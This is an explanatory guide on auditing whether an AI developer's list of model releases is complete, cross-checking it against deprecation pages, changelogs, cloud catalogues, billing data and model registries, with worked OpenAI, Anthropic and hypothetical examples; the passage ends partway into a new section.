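A retirement notice is evidence that a model was released, even if the auditor has found no launch announcement, because a developer can only retire a model that somebody was able to use. Developers publish these notices to warn customers that their software will stop working. A team that skipped a model's safety review would still need to do so before withdrawing it.

Anthropic's deprecations page is unusually helpful because it lists active models too, including the restricted Mythos ones. Its status table has 25 models, but 13 older ones appear only in the history further down the page, so an auditor who copied only the table would miss about a third of the identifiers.

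The page also gives indirect evidence of launch dates. For every active 2026 model whose launch appears in Anthropic's logs, the earliest retirement date is exactly one year after the launch. The earliest retirement date for Opus 4.7, for example, is 16 April 2027, which supports the apps log's launch date of 16 April over the API catalogue's date of 14 April.

OpenAI's deprecations page lists upcoming shutdowns but not past ones. It includes gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a restricted model that may be missing from the API catalogue, and anyone can read that entry without an account. However, a model may be in use for months or years before its retirement notice appears.

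How often an auditor needs to save the page depends on how much notice the developer gives. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. An auditor who saves the page once a month could miss a preview model's only appearance.

Older notices can change as well. In an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the entry dated 13 August 2025 gives 22 October as the retirement date for two Claude Sonnet 3.5 snapshots, while the table on the same page has 29 October. The current page has 28 October and recommends claude-sonnet-5-5 as the replacement, a model Anthropic launched more than a year after the entry's date. The identifiers are the same in both copies, so the page is still evidence that the models existed, but not a record of what Anthropic told customers in August 2025.

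### Announcements and system cards

Developers publish announcements when they want attention for a launch, so these posts cover major models well and small updates poorly. A company might record changes such as OpenAI's image fix and moves of chat-latest only in its changelog. One announcement can also cover more than one model. Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one blog post, although they went to different groups of customers.

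A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic lists its cards by model, which makes them easy to match against an inventory. They are still a weak test of completeness, because a card depends on the same testing that the auditor wants to check. (Developers don't always publish a card even for a model they tested.)

The same weakness affects Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models that need extra safeguards because of their capabilities. It names three restricted Mythos models and gives a date for each. But Anthropic adds a model only after deciding that its capabilities warrant it, so a model that nobody assessed would probably be absent. The dates show when Anthropic designated each model, which explains how Fable 5.1 can be dated 31 August there and 1 September in the platform's release notes.

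### Records that other organisations keep

Cloud companies resell many developers' models and publish their own catalogues. A cloud company adds an entry when it prepares to offer a model, and the developer's safety team can't edit that entry. By the three questions for judging a record, a cloud catalogue is therefore more independent than the developer's own catalogue, though the cloud company probably gets its descriptions from the developer.

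Some cloud companies publicly document models that few customers can use. Microsoft's catalogue has a page titled *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has one for GPT-5.6 Cyber. An auditor can get these names without special access and then ask each model's developer for its sign-offs.

Searching a cloud catalogue by software takes more care. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that resells models, has two endpoints, and AWS's *Get list of models* describes a separate way to list the models on each. GPT-5.6 Cyber isn't available on the older-style endpoint, bedrock-runtime, and AWS's page for Claude Mythos 5 gives an identifier only for the other one, bedrock-mantle. An auditor who queried only bedrock-runtime could miss both models.

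Platforms also use different names for the same model. Anthropic's identifier for Claude Haiku 3.5 was claude-3-5-haiku-20241022. Bedrock added a prefix and a version number, giving anthropic.claude-3-5-haiku-20241022-v1:0, and Google used claude-3-5-haiku@20241022. Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, uses Anthropic's identifiers unchanged, according to AWS's *Available models*. An auditor who doesn't allow for these variations might count one model as three.

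Cloud companies also set their own retirement dates, which can extend a model's life. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists the shutdown date as 23 August. Some customers may keep access even after a model's end-of-life date, because AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* allows for private arrangements to extend it. The public catalogue wouldn't show who has one.

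A cloud catalogue doesn't list a model that the developer sells only directly. In August 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not generally available through cloud companies, so an auditor would have had to find it in OpenAI's own documents.

An auditor can use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to find dated captures of changelogs and deprecation pages from before the audit began. A capture proves that its text was online by that date, but the archive would miss a model that was listed and removed between two captures. The archive is also unlikely to hold API catalogues, because requesting one requires an API key. The best substitute may be a programmer's blog post that includes a saved response, like hikari-dev's.

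Governments may also hold records of a few models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a notice that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US government approved it. The government presumably has its own record of that approval. An agency that tests a model before launch would also have a record of when it got access. Neither record depends on the developer's inventory.

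These records are hard to use, however, because an agency may keep them confidential, know the model by a code name, or have tested a version that the developer never released. An entry would therefore be a reason to ask what happened to the model rather than evidence of a missing release. If the developer supplies copies of its correspondence with the agency, the auditor should treat them like any other outside record obtained through the developer.

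The table compares what each record can show, assuming that the auditor has queried it fully and saved dated copies.

| Record | New public model | Restricted model | Moved alias | Change with no new identifier | Model since retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API catalogue | Yes | Depends on the account | No | Rarely, through a changed field | Yes, on request |
| OpenAI's API catalogue | Yes | Sometimes not, even with access | No | No | Only in earlier saved copies |
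| Changelogs | Yes | Often | Sometimes, without the snapshot's name | If the developer thinks customers should know | Yes, if old entries remain |
| Deprecation pages | Anthropic: yes; OpenAI: only once it schedules a shutdown | Sometimes | No | No | Anthropic: yes; OpenAI: only in earlier saved copies |
| Announcements and system cards | Usually, for major models | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if still online |
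| Cloud catalogues | If the cloud company sells it | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes, with a later retirement date |
| Archived web pages | If the captured page named it | If the captured page named it | If the captured page mentioned it | If the captured page mentioned it | Yes, if a capture exists |
| Government access records | Only if an agency tested or approved it | Only if an agency tested or approved it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if the agency shares its records |

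## What do billing records and model registries add?

Catalogues and changelogs show which models a developer told customers it was offering. Billing records are based on customers' use of a model, so an auditor may find a release in them that nobody recorded elsewhere. A model registry, the internal database in which engineers track model versions, can show which versions they put into service and when.

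### From a request to a bill

Suppose a customer sends Heron a question of 1,200 tokens and gets an answer of 300. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and most developers charge by the token.) The serving system, which runs the model, logs the time, the customer's API key, the model's identifier and the two token counts. The billing system adds up the token counts for each customer and model. It then finds the matching billing identifier, the code under which the developer charges for that kind of use, and applies the price. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this request costs $0.0081.

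Each step from log to invoice can lose detail. The log line may record the exact snapshot, while the invoice may list only "Heron, input tokens". An auditor should ask for totals taken as close to the log as possible, and use invoices mainly to check that nobody has altered those totals.

### What customers can see

Customers can retrieve much of this data themselves. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes one report that counts tokens by the minute, hour or day, and another that gives daily costs in dollars. Both reports can identify the model. The sample response in *get cost report* has a line described as "Claude Sonnet 4 Usage - Input Tokens", with the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-20250514 in a separate field. If Anthropic had sold a second Sonnet 4 snapshot at the same price, its description might well have been identical, and only the model field would have distinguished them.

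OpenAI's *Usage* documents ten usage reports, divided by product, and a cost report. Seven of the ten usage reports can include the model's name. The cost report has no model field, so customers must rely on the wording of the line item to tell which model a charge relates to.

As with catalogue queries, the wrong report or settings can leave out models without an error.

| What the auditor retrieves | What is missing |
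|---|---|
| Anthropic's cost report only | Use under Priority Tier, which Anthropic bills differently |
| Anthropic's usage report, filtered by API key | Requests from the Workbench, which have no key |
| Anthropic's daily usage report, first page only | Everything after the first seven days, by default |
| OpenAI's completions report only | Image, speech, transcription, embedding and moderation models |
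| OpenAI's usage reports, not grouped by model | Every model name |

A full year of daily figures from Anthropic takes at least 12 pages, because a page holds 31 days at most.

New ways of running an existing model can also be hard to spot. Anthropic offers a fast mode as a research preview, and its usage report separates fast from standard requests only if the customer adds a special header to the query. An auditor who groups usage only by model would not see that some users had started using fast mode.

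Another field roughly indicates a model's age. Anthropic reports where it processed a request, but the value is always "not_available" for models released before February 2026. An unfamiliar identifier with an actual location, such as "us", therefore probably belongs to a model released in that month or later.

Each of these usage reports covers only one customer, so none can show every release. But a developer that can show each customer its use by model and minute must hold similar detail for all customers. The auditor can therefore reasonably ask for the total use of each model identifier across all accounts, including identifiers that have no price.

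Customers' copies are still useful for checking that total, especially copies from companies that get early or restricted access. At Anthropic, only an organisation's administrators can create the key needed to retrieve the reports, so the auditor needs the customer's help and should either watch the customer run the query or run it with them. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can't retrieve the reports by software and have to use the usage and cost pages on Anthropic's website.

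### Catching a moved alias

Usage data may show when an alias moved, which catalogues leave out. When a customer calls heron-latest, the serving system chooses a snapshot. If the log records which snapshot it used, the move on 16 June appears as a sudden shift in traffic. The second snapshot might have 3% of Heron's tokens on 15 June and 90% on 17 June, though no customer changed any code.

If the log holds only the name the customer typed, the totals for heron-latest look the same before and after the move. The sample code in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* filters usage by dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which suggests that OpenAI's meter can distinguish snapshots. But the code doesn't prove that a request to an alias appears under the snapshot's name.

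An auditor can test which model name the meter records by opening an account, creating a new API key, sending 100 short requests to the alias and retrieving the usage for that key, grouped by model. Anthropic says its data typically appears within five minutes. The auditor can also check whether the meter counted everything, since they know how much text went in and came out.

The documentation's sample responses can't replace this experiment, because they are no more reliable here than for catalogues. For example, the sample response in Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* shows use of claude-opus-4-6 about six months before that model was released.

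### Cloud companies' price lists

AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud publish machine-readable price lists. Each entry describes a billable item and gives its code, unit and price. Anyone can query Azure's list without an account, while Google's requires an API key. AWS can return the list that applied on a past date, which helps an auditor look for models that are no longer offered.

An auditor can't count each price code as a separate release. If a cloud company sells Heron in six regions, with standard and batch processing, and charges separately for four kinds of token, one snapshot has 48 codes. One code may also cover every snapshot that sells at the same price. Some entries identify a snapshot by date and others name only the model, so the auditor has to reduce the list to distinct model names and treat each as one or more possible releases.

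A price code shows only that the company was ready to charge for something. Customers may not have had access yet, and a model sold under a private contract may never appear on the public list. If a code has no counterpart in the inventory, that is a reason to ask for the usage recorded under it.

### Use that nobody pays for

Billing records don't cover releases that nobody pays for. Heron's free tier, opened on 1 July, produces no invoices, and neither does a free preview for fifty partners or use by the developer's own staff. Chat app subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and their bills usually list the subscription plan rather than the models behind it.

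Developers may meter use even when nobody pays for it, because they need to plan capacity and enforce limits. OpenAI, for instance, provides a usage report for its moderation models, which detect harmful content and have long been free. Anthropic's *Get Token Usage Over Time* documents a report that divides an organisation's tokens by product as well as by model, with "chat" as one product. An auditor should therefore ask for all metered use, paid or unpaid, because a request for "billing data" could produce an export that omits every line with a zero charge.

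Such lines can also be lost by accident. To prepare a revenue report, an analyst might match each identifier in the usage data to a price and keep only the rows that match. Any model without a price drops out, and the remaining rows look complete. The query that hid unreviewed models from the manager's quarterly report had the same kind of fault.

### A control total

A list of releases has no dollar total, but an auditor can add up customers' use of the listed releases and compare the sum with a separately counted total, which accountants call a control total.

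Suppose the serving logs of Heron's developer total 1,000 billion tokens for the year. The auditor adds up the tokens for every model on the inventory and gets 985 billion. The other 15 billion, or 1.5%, came from something that isn't on the inventory, and the developer has to explain them even if no one has found an unlisted name. The records may no longer contain one, because many companies delete detailed logs after a few weeks and keep only the totals.

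The developer's explanation might look like this.

| Source of the tokens | Billion tokens | Missing release? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of listed models, logged under an engineering code | 7 | No |
| A filter model that screens customers' requests | 5 | Not a separate one, though a change to the filter may count |
| Staff use of an unreleased snapshot | 2 | Depends on whether the inventory covers internal deployment |
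| Fifty outside companies using an unlisted preview | 1 | Yes |

The auditor needs evidence for each row, such as the test schedule for the first row. Otherwise, the developer could attribute all 15 billion tokens to testing, which would make the comparison useless.

The smallest row in this example, the preview, matters most. Even a 1% tolerance would be too loose, because it would allow 10 billion unexplained tokens, enough to hide ten previews of that size. Breaking the difference down by customer and week would probably work better, because a preview that is 0.1% of the year's tokens may be most of what one partner used in March.

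Errors can also cancel out. If the logs count repeated requests twice for listed models, the sum for those models is too high and the gap shrinks. An overcount of 15 billion tokens would close the gap.

The total must come from a counter that works without a list of known models. A good candidate is the gateway, the system that routes requests to models. If the developer instead adds up the models in its billing database, both sides of the comparison leave out the same models and the difference is zero. Models that bypass the gateway, including copies that run in a cloud company's data centres, need a separate total.

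Tokens don't suit every model either. OpenAI counts images for image models, characters for speech and seconds for transcription. An auditor who wants a single total could count requests instead, since OpenAI's reports for all of these give the number of requests. The web search report gives a count too, but another report may already include those requests.

A control total cannot reveal a snapshot served under another model's name. If an engineer replaces the weights behind heron-2026-03-10 but keeps the identifier, every token is still counted under a listed model.

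### What a registry records

A registry may reveal such a swap, because engineers use it to keep track of the weights themselves. One example is MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, though large AI developers may well have built their own registries. An engineer registers a model under a name, and MLflow numbers each new version and records its creation time and a link to the files that contain its weights. Engineers can also attach tags to a version, or give it an alias such as "champion", which other software uses to find the version it should run.

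Teams can promote a model version in MLflow in several ways. Older set-ups move the version through fixed stages (Staging, Production and Archived), which MLflow has deprecated. Newer ones move an alias to the version, or copy the version into a separate registered model reserved for production. An auditor has to learn which method a team used, and whether it changed during the year, before asking for a list of promotions.

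Approvals need similar care because a team may record them with only a tag, such as "validation_status: approved". Unless the developer restricts who can set the tag, the engineer who wants to ship the model could also approve it.

A registry's current state doesn't reliably show which versions were in production earlier. Suppose that on 4 August the developer of Heron promotes version 8 to production. Customers complain, so an engineer restores version 7 the next day and deletes version 8 two weeks later. An auditor who opens the registry in December finds version 7 in production and no version 8, although customers used version 8 for a day.

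The auditor therefore needs a record of past changes as well as the current entries. In MLflow, moving an alias overwrites the old setting, and the standard open-source registry keeps no list of earlier ones. The auditor has to get the history from somewhere else, such as the database's logs, backups, or the messages that recent versions of MLflow can send to another system when someone creates a model version or sets an alias. Ideally, those messages go to a store that the registry's administrators can't edit.

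The auditor can check that the history is complete by replaying it. Starting from the versions in production on 1 January, the auditor applies every promotion, reversal and deletion in order, and should arrive at the versions in production on 31 December. If the result is different, an event is missing. The replay won't reveal a missing promotion if its reversal is also missing, because the two cancel out. Gaps in the version numbers can help the auditor find these missing pairs. If the registry goes from version 7 to version 9, somebody created a version 8, and the developer should be able to say what happened to it.

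Each promotion in the replayed history is a possible release, and so is each reversal, since it changes what users get. Some will turn out not to be releases, because a version can be marked as in production in the registry days before any customer can reach it, or may serve only the developer's staff.

### Serving a model without registering it

Engineers can start a model directly from a file, without using the registry, if they have the weights and the settings that the serving software needs. This might happen in an emergency, or because a research team runs its own servers and has never used the registry. A developer can also send the weights to a partner to serve on its own machines.

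The auditor can look for this by starting from the servers. Most serving systems record the files they load, and the auditor can ask for a hash of each weights file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never share one. If a production server loaded a file whose hash matches no registered version, customers may have used weights that the registry doesn't contain. The same comparison would detect the weights that the engineer swapped in behind heron-2026-03-10, provided the hash comes from the file the server loaded and not from the registry entry.

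### When one form fills every record

If the inventory, the price codes and the registry all draw on the same source, their agreement is not strong evidence that the inventory is complete. Suppose all three list the same 40 releases because a product manager fills in a launch form for each model, and the form creates an entry in each record. If a team skips the form, its model is missing from all three, and the records still match. For the same reason, the auditor can't use the overlap between the records to estimate how many releases are missing.

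Billing records and model registries can be less independent than they look, because the same event triggers every entry in both. They may still do well on the other two questions, who writes a record and who can alter it, since finance may own the price codes and engineering the registry, and neither team may be able to edit the other's data.

Creation times often reveal that a single form produced several records. If a model's inventory line, price code and registry entry were all created in the same second by the same automated account, they almost certainly came from one source. Repeated mistakes, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date in all three records, are another sign. The auditor should also ask to see where an employee first types each field, and look for a release that is in one record but not the others. Finding one is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the records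 can differ.

Metered tokens come from use of a model rather than from the form, so they can remain independent even when the price codes are not. This depends on how the serving system treats an identifier that has no price code. If it refuses the request, a model can't reach customers through that system without the form, and the auditor can test the refusal as a control. If it accepts the request and logs the tokens without a price, the unpriced tokens are the best place to look for a missing release. The worst design for an auditor charges the request to a default code, such as the one for the developer's most popular model, because the unlisted model's use is then recorded under a listed one. An auditor can find out which design the system uses by asking the developer to serve a dummy model without a form in a test environment.

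### Do audited accounts make billing data safer to use?

A company that sells shares to the public has to satisfy financial auditors about its revenue, which for an AI developer depends largely on metered use. This requirement now applies to Anthropic. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to register its shares, which began trading on Nasdaq in November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

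The filing did not by itself bring the billing systems under audited controls. A company needs audited accounts to register its shares, but an auditor can give an opinion on the accounts without giving one on the controls behind them. Under long-standing SEC rules, a newly listed company does not have to include its managers' assessment of those controls, or an auditor's opinion on them, in its first annual report. On the cover of the form, Anthropic describes itself as a non-accelerated filer, a category exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls.

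That exemption will probably be short. A company leaves the category once it has reported to the SEC for a year and outside investors hold enough of its shares. The threshold for the largest category is $700 million, and Anthropic's offering was more than 100 times that. Anthropic also did not mark itself as an emerging growth company, a status that can postpone the auditor's opinion for up to five years. If its financial year ends in December and the rules stay the same, the first opinion on its controls would come in early 2028, soon after the first Illinois audits can begin.

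That work would almost certainly include billing. The financial auditor would want to confirm that the meter records customers' use, that only authorised staff can change prices, and that nobody can edit the logs unnoticed. These controls would also help a safety auditor, because they make the usage data harder to alter and less likely to omit paid requests.

A financial audit would add little about small or unpaid releases. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the unlisted preview in the control-total example would have brought in $5,000, far too little to matter to the accounts of a company of Anthropic's size. If it was free, it brought in nothing. A financial auditor also has no reason to care which of two snapshots answered a request if both cost the same.

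The financial auditor's published opinion covers financial controls as a whole. It wouldn't describe the tests of the meter or list the models in the billing data. A safety auditor who wants to rely on those tests would need the developer's own records of them, and should check whether the tests covered unpriced use.

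## How are the lists matched?

An auditor can't directly compare an inventory with one or more independent records, because they name, date and group the same models differently. The auditor first has to put them into a common form. A mistake in this step can make the inventory appear to omit a release when it doesn't or, worse, hide a real omission.

### Fix the unit and the period

In the examples below, the auditor and the developer have agreed to count each snapshot that someone outside the developer could use. If they also count each time an alias moves to a different snapshot or a new group of users gets access, the auditor matches entries by event and date as well as by name.

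The auditor and the developer also need a cut-off rule for deciding which period an event near the boundary belongs to. Suppose Heron's developer opens a snapshot to customers at 5:30 pm on 31 December 2026 in San Francisco. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many computer systems use, it is already 1:30 am on 1 January 2027. If the inventory uses local time and the billing system uses UTC, the release is dated 2026 in the inventory and 2027 in the billing records. Neither audit would cover the release if the 2026 auditor went by the billing date and the 2027 auditor went by the inventory date. Either time zone works if both audits apply it to every record.

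Whether a list counts snapshots or alias moves can change the year in which a release falls. According to its changelog, OpenAI released four audio snapshots on 15 December 2025 but didn't move the matching aliases to them until 13 January 2026. That day it also moved the alias of its video model, sora-2, to sora-2-2025-12-08, a snapshot that no earlier entry mentions. The snapshot's name suggests December, but the first evidence of access in the changelog is from January, so an auditor would need usage data to choose the year.

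An announcement's date isn't a safe substitute for the release date, because the announcement may come later. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, wrote on 22 December that OpenAI had released the audio snapshots "last week". If a similar post had appeared two weeks later, using its date would have put a December release in the wrong year.

The auditor then obtains each record directly and saves the query with the raw output. ISACA recommends checking the filters used to produce a report, including its dates. A common mistake is to end a query at midnight at the start of 31 December, which leaves out that entire day.

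It is safer to collect an extra month of data on either side of the period, match the lists, and then apply the cut-off. If the auditor cuts both lists at the year's end before matching them, a release dated 31 December in one record and 1 January in the other will look unmatched.

### Put the names into one form

The auditor normalises identifiers by rewriting them in one format, with the same capitalisation, separators and date style, and removing anything a cloud company added.

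| Name in the record | Where it comes from | Normalised name |
|---|---|---|
| anthropic.claude-3-5-haiku-20241022-v1:0 | Amazon Bedrock | claude-3-5-haiku-2024-10-22 |
| claude-3-5-haiku@20241022 | Google Cloud | claude-3-5-haiku-2024-10-22 |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts and 2025-12-15, in separate columns | Microsoft's retirement table | gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 |
| GPT-5-mini-2025-08-07 | An OpenAI notice quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed* | gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 |

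The auditor should keep the original name beside the normalised one, because normalising can give two different releases the same name. For example, removing the dates makes gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 indistinguishable from the March 2025 snapshot of the same speech model. Customers could tell the two apart, and in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* one asked OpenAI to keep the March snapshot because of complaints that the December one didn't follow instructions properly.

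Software that pairs names by similarity is a poor choice for matching the lists. The names gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2 differ by only one character but refer to different models, while Bedrock's name for Claude Haiku 3.5 is 15 characters longer than Anthropic's name for the same model. Explicit rules for each platform take longer to write, but another auditor can check them.

### Replace each alias with a snapshot

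The auditor needs to know which snapshot each alias in a record pointed to on a particular date. The changelog supports this table for gpt-audio-mini, one of the aliases that OpenAI moved in January 2026.

| Dates | Snapshot behind gpt-audio-mini |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 to 12 January 2026 | gpt-audio-mini-2025-10-06 |
| From 13 January 2026 | gpt-audio-mini-2025-12-15 |

An alias does not always point to the newest snapshot. For 29 days, the gpt-audio-mini alias pointed to an older one. A user's map in *Clarification needed* suggests a much longer lag for gpt-4o. It shows the alias pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI released another that November.

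OpenAI's model page for gpt-audio-mini shows the current target but no history. The best source for past targets is the developer's own routing settings, if the developer kept old versions. An auditor can use a forum user's map to decide what to ask about, but shouldn't treat it as proof.

If an alias moved from one snapshot to another during the period a billing entry covers, the auditor should split the entry. The June entry for heron-latest becomes two lines, one for the March snapshot up to the 16th and one for the second snapshot after that.

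### Match in three passes

The auditor first links items that have the same normalised name. The auditor then applies rules written in advance for differences that normalising can't settle, such as a record that leaves out snapshot dates. Finally, a person looks at whatever remains.

```
prepare(record):
    for each entry:
        save the original name and date
        normalise the name and convert the date to UTC
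        if the name is an alias:
            replace it with each snapshot behind it on those dates
    combine entries that refer to the same snapshot

inventory   = prepare(developer's list)
independent = prepare(billing data)

for test in [same name, written rule, human judgement]:
    for each unmatched item in independent:
        find the unmatched inventory items that pass the test
        if there is exactly one:
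            link the pair and record the test and the evidence

apply the cut-off to linked pairs and leftovers
report leftovers in independent    # billed but not listed
report leftovers in inventory      # listed but not billed
```

The order matters. If the rules ran first, a loosely matching item could take an inventory entry that had an exact partner elsewhere.

The procedure covers every item, so it tests both the completeness and the accuracy of the inventory. Part of the result for Heron's developer might look like this.

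| Billing data | Inventory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| heron-2026-03-10 | heron-2026-03-10 | Exact match |
| Heron@20260526, from a reseller | heron-2026-05-26 | Exact match after normalising |
| heron-latest, 17 to 30 June | heron-2026-05-26 | Alias for a snapshot already matched, so not a new item |
| heron-code, first used 14 July | heron-code-2026-07-06, released 13 July | Match by rule: same name without the date, first use within three days of release, one candidate |
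| Project Egret, batch | heron-small-2026-08-04 | Match by hand: a customer contract gives both names |
| heron-chem-preview | None | Billed but not listed |
| None | heron-voice-2026-09-15 | Listed but not billed |

The three-day allowance applies to the gap between first use and the release date in the inventory. It would work less well with the date in a snapshot's name, which may be weeks before the launch, as with Claude Opus 4.5, or after it. For example, OpenAI's changelog lists o3-deep-research-2025-06-26 under 24 June 2025, two days before the date in its name.

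#### One entry, several releases

Many billing codes can refer to one snapshot, and combining them does no harm. Linking several snapshots to one inventory line needs more care, because a line can be as broad as OpenAI's changelog entry for 6 October 2025, which covers six new models. If the inventory has one line for "Heron Small" and the billing data has two Heron Small snapshots, linking both to that line would hide the possibility that only one was reviewed. The developer should say which snapshot the line refers to and show the sign-off, and the auditor should leave the other unmatched.

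Auditors should be just as cautious when matching by hand. They should leave doubtful pairs unmatched, because a wrong link can permanently hide an unreviewed release, while a missed link only means asking the developer one more question. The developer's staff can supply evidence, but the auditor should decide, and a second auditor should probably review every match made by hand.

#### Why the auditor can match everything

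Financial auditors usually test samples because a large company may issue millions of invoices. An AI developer has far fewer releases to check. OpenAI's changelog lists about 37 new model names between January and 13 November 2026. An auditor who spent half an hour on each could trace them all in less than 19 hours.

With tens or even hundreds of releases, there is little reason to check only a sample. The count could reach the thousands if the agreed unit includes every change to a filter. In that case, the first two passes can run automatically, and people can handle the rest.

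### Tracing 20 OpenAI snapshots

OpenAI's public documents are good for practice. A copy of the deprecations page from 18 November 2026 lists 20 affected snapshots with dates in 2025 or 2026. The changelog goes back to October 2023, so an auditor can look for all 20 in it. This tests the completeness of the changelog, not of OpenAI's internal release inventory, which isn't public.

| Result | Snapshots | Number |
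|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the release entry gives the full identifier | gpt-realtime-mini, gpt-audio-mini, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-tts (all 15 December 2025) | 4 |
| Near match: an entry on the snapshot's date gives the name without the date | gpt-4o-mini-tts and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe (20 March 2025); gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini (14 April); o3 (16 April); o3-pro (10 June); gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano (7 August); gpt-5-pro (6 October); gpt-5.1 (13 November); gpt-image-1.5 (16 December); gpt-5.4-nano (17 March 2026); gpt-image-2 (21 April 2026) | 14 |
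| Gap: no entry announces the model | gpt-realtime and gpt-audio (both 28 August 2025) | 2 |

The 14 near matches are strong because the name and the date both agree. An auditor who accepted only exact matches would report 16 gaps instead of two and would mostly follow up on formatting differences.

A plain text search for the full identifiers would also go wrong. It would find nine of the 20, but five of those appear in full only in later entries about something else. For example, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 first appears in full in the 13 January 2026 entry about moved aliases, so using that entry's date as the release date would put the model in the wrong year.

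The matching rule has to compare whole names, because a search that accepts partial matches can miss gaps. For example, a search for "gpt-realtime" would also match "gpt-realtime-mini", which OpenAI released in October 2025, so it would find no gap even if "gpt-realtime" were missing from the list.

#### Filling the two gaps

The changelog entry for 28 August 2025 announces that the Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for live voice conversations, is generally available, but it doesn't name a model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025), published the same day, identifies the model as gpt-realtime.

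OpenAI's model page for gpt-audio links that alias to the snapshot gpt-audio-2025-08-28, but doesn't give a launch date. In the OpenAI forum thread *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, priyata.kaneria asked about an audio model that returned an error, and another user replied with creation times from the API catalogue. These show that the snapshot was created early on 27 August and the alias just after midnight on 28 August.

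The reply doesn't give a time zone, so either date could be off by a day. But according to the forum's *Introducing GPT-Realtime in the API* (2025), the launch livestream began at 17:00 UTC on 28 August, which is after both creation times in any time zone. The reply also gives gpt-audio-mini-2025-10-06 a creation time three days before the model was announced in the changelog. A creation time is therefore good evidence that a model existed, but weaker evidence of when customers could use it.

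#### How complete is the changelog?

The changelog records the release of 18 of the 20 snapshots (90%), but that probably overstates its coverage. The 20 are models with dated names that OpenAI has decided to retire, and other models may be harder to find. The deprecations page also includes gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, a transcription model that tells speakers apart. It first appears in the changelog in August 2026, when OpenAI announced its retirement, although Microsoft gives its version date as 15 October 2025. A user's list in *Deprecation notice* includes two names missing from the changelog, gpt-5-search-api-2025-10-14 and gpt-5.2-pro-2025-12-11.

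Other announcements also have gaps. The changelog lists four audio snapshots for 15 December 2025, but the announcement reproduced in the forum's *New Audio Model Snapshots in the Realtime-API* leaves out one of them, gpt-audio-mini.

The result can also depend on when the auditor saved the pages. A copy of the changelog saved on 11 August 2026 has no entry for 22 April, but the copy saved on 13 November has one about two research models that OpenAI was retiring. OpenAI probably added that entry at least 111 days after its listed date. Between the two copies, an alias in the 7 August entry also changed from daybreak-red-latest to gpt-daybreak-red-latest, which would break an exact match.

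The deprecations page changed too. The table that the user quoted to priyata.kaneria in July lists gpt-realtime and gpt-audio only as aliases. By 18 November, OpenAI had added their dated snapshots. An auditor who collected dated names from the page in July would have missed these two snapshots, which are also missing from the changelog.

### Errors in shutdown notices

Customers who depend on a model read shutdown notices closely, so OpenAI's forum is a good place to look for mistakes in them. One of the clearest mistakes is in a notice that OpenAI emailed to customers in spring 2026, quoted in *Deprecation notice*. It listed gpt-4-turbo for shutdown on 23 October. A customer pointed out that gpt-4-turbo is an alias for gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which the notice didn't mention, and asked whether that snapshot would be shut down too.

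An auditor who copied the notice into a list of snapshots would record an alias as a model and miss the snapshot it points to. With an alias table, the auditor can add the snapshot, marked as an inference until the developer confirms it. A reply in *Clarification needed* says the snapshot was missing "initially", which suggests that OpenAI later corrected the list.

The notice, as the forum user pasted it, could cause other errors in software that reads it. Two identifiers run together as o3-mini-2025-01-31o4-mini-2025-04-16, so a program that reads one name per line would record a nonexistent model and miss both real ones. The notice also gives October as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, which the customer says had already shut down in March. In a later table, the customer reconciles the dates by applying October only to versions that customers had fine-tuned.

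A retirement notice can name a model that never existed. In July 2026, OpenAI told customers that gpt-4o-audio would remain available until January 2027. When priyata.kaneria tried to use it, the API returned an error, and another user explained that every real identifier beginning with gpt-4o-audio also contained "preview". OpenAI's page still listed gpt-4o-audio on 18 November. A retirement notice is usually good evidence of a release, but the auditor should confirm the exact name in a second record before counting the model as missing from the inventory.

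Timing causes similar confusion. A customer complained on the forum that OpenAI had emailed a shutdown notice for the speech models tts-1 and gpt-4o-mini-tts but hadn't listed them on its deprecations page. The copy of the page from 18 November lists both, with a notice date of 1 October. The customer may still have been right, because the notice date doesn't show when OpenAI added the rows. Only a copy saved at the time of the complaint could show whether the models were listed then.

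Rows have reportedly come and gone before. In *Deprecation notice*, a customer noticed that the March 2025 snapshot of gpt-4o-mini-tts had disappeared from the page, and another poster later reported that it was back. The snapshot's shutdown date has also changed, from 23 July 2026 in the emailed notice to 6 January 2027 on the page.

One-day differences between dates may come from time zones. The email quoted in *Clarification needed* says that GPT-5 will shut down on 10 December 2026, but the deprecations page says 11 December. VentureBeat reported that access to chatgpt-4o-latest would end on 16 February 2026, while the customer's table in *Deprecation notice* has 17 February. Midnight UTC falls on the previous afternoon in San Francisco, which would explain both differences, though OpenAI hasn't given a reason. An auditor can accept a one-day difference when the names agree, unless the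 date is next to the cut-off.

### Forty listed releases and 45 billed ones

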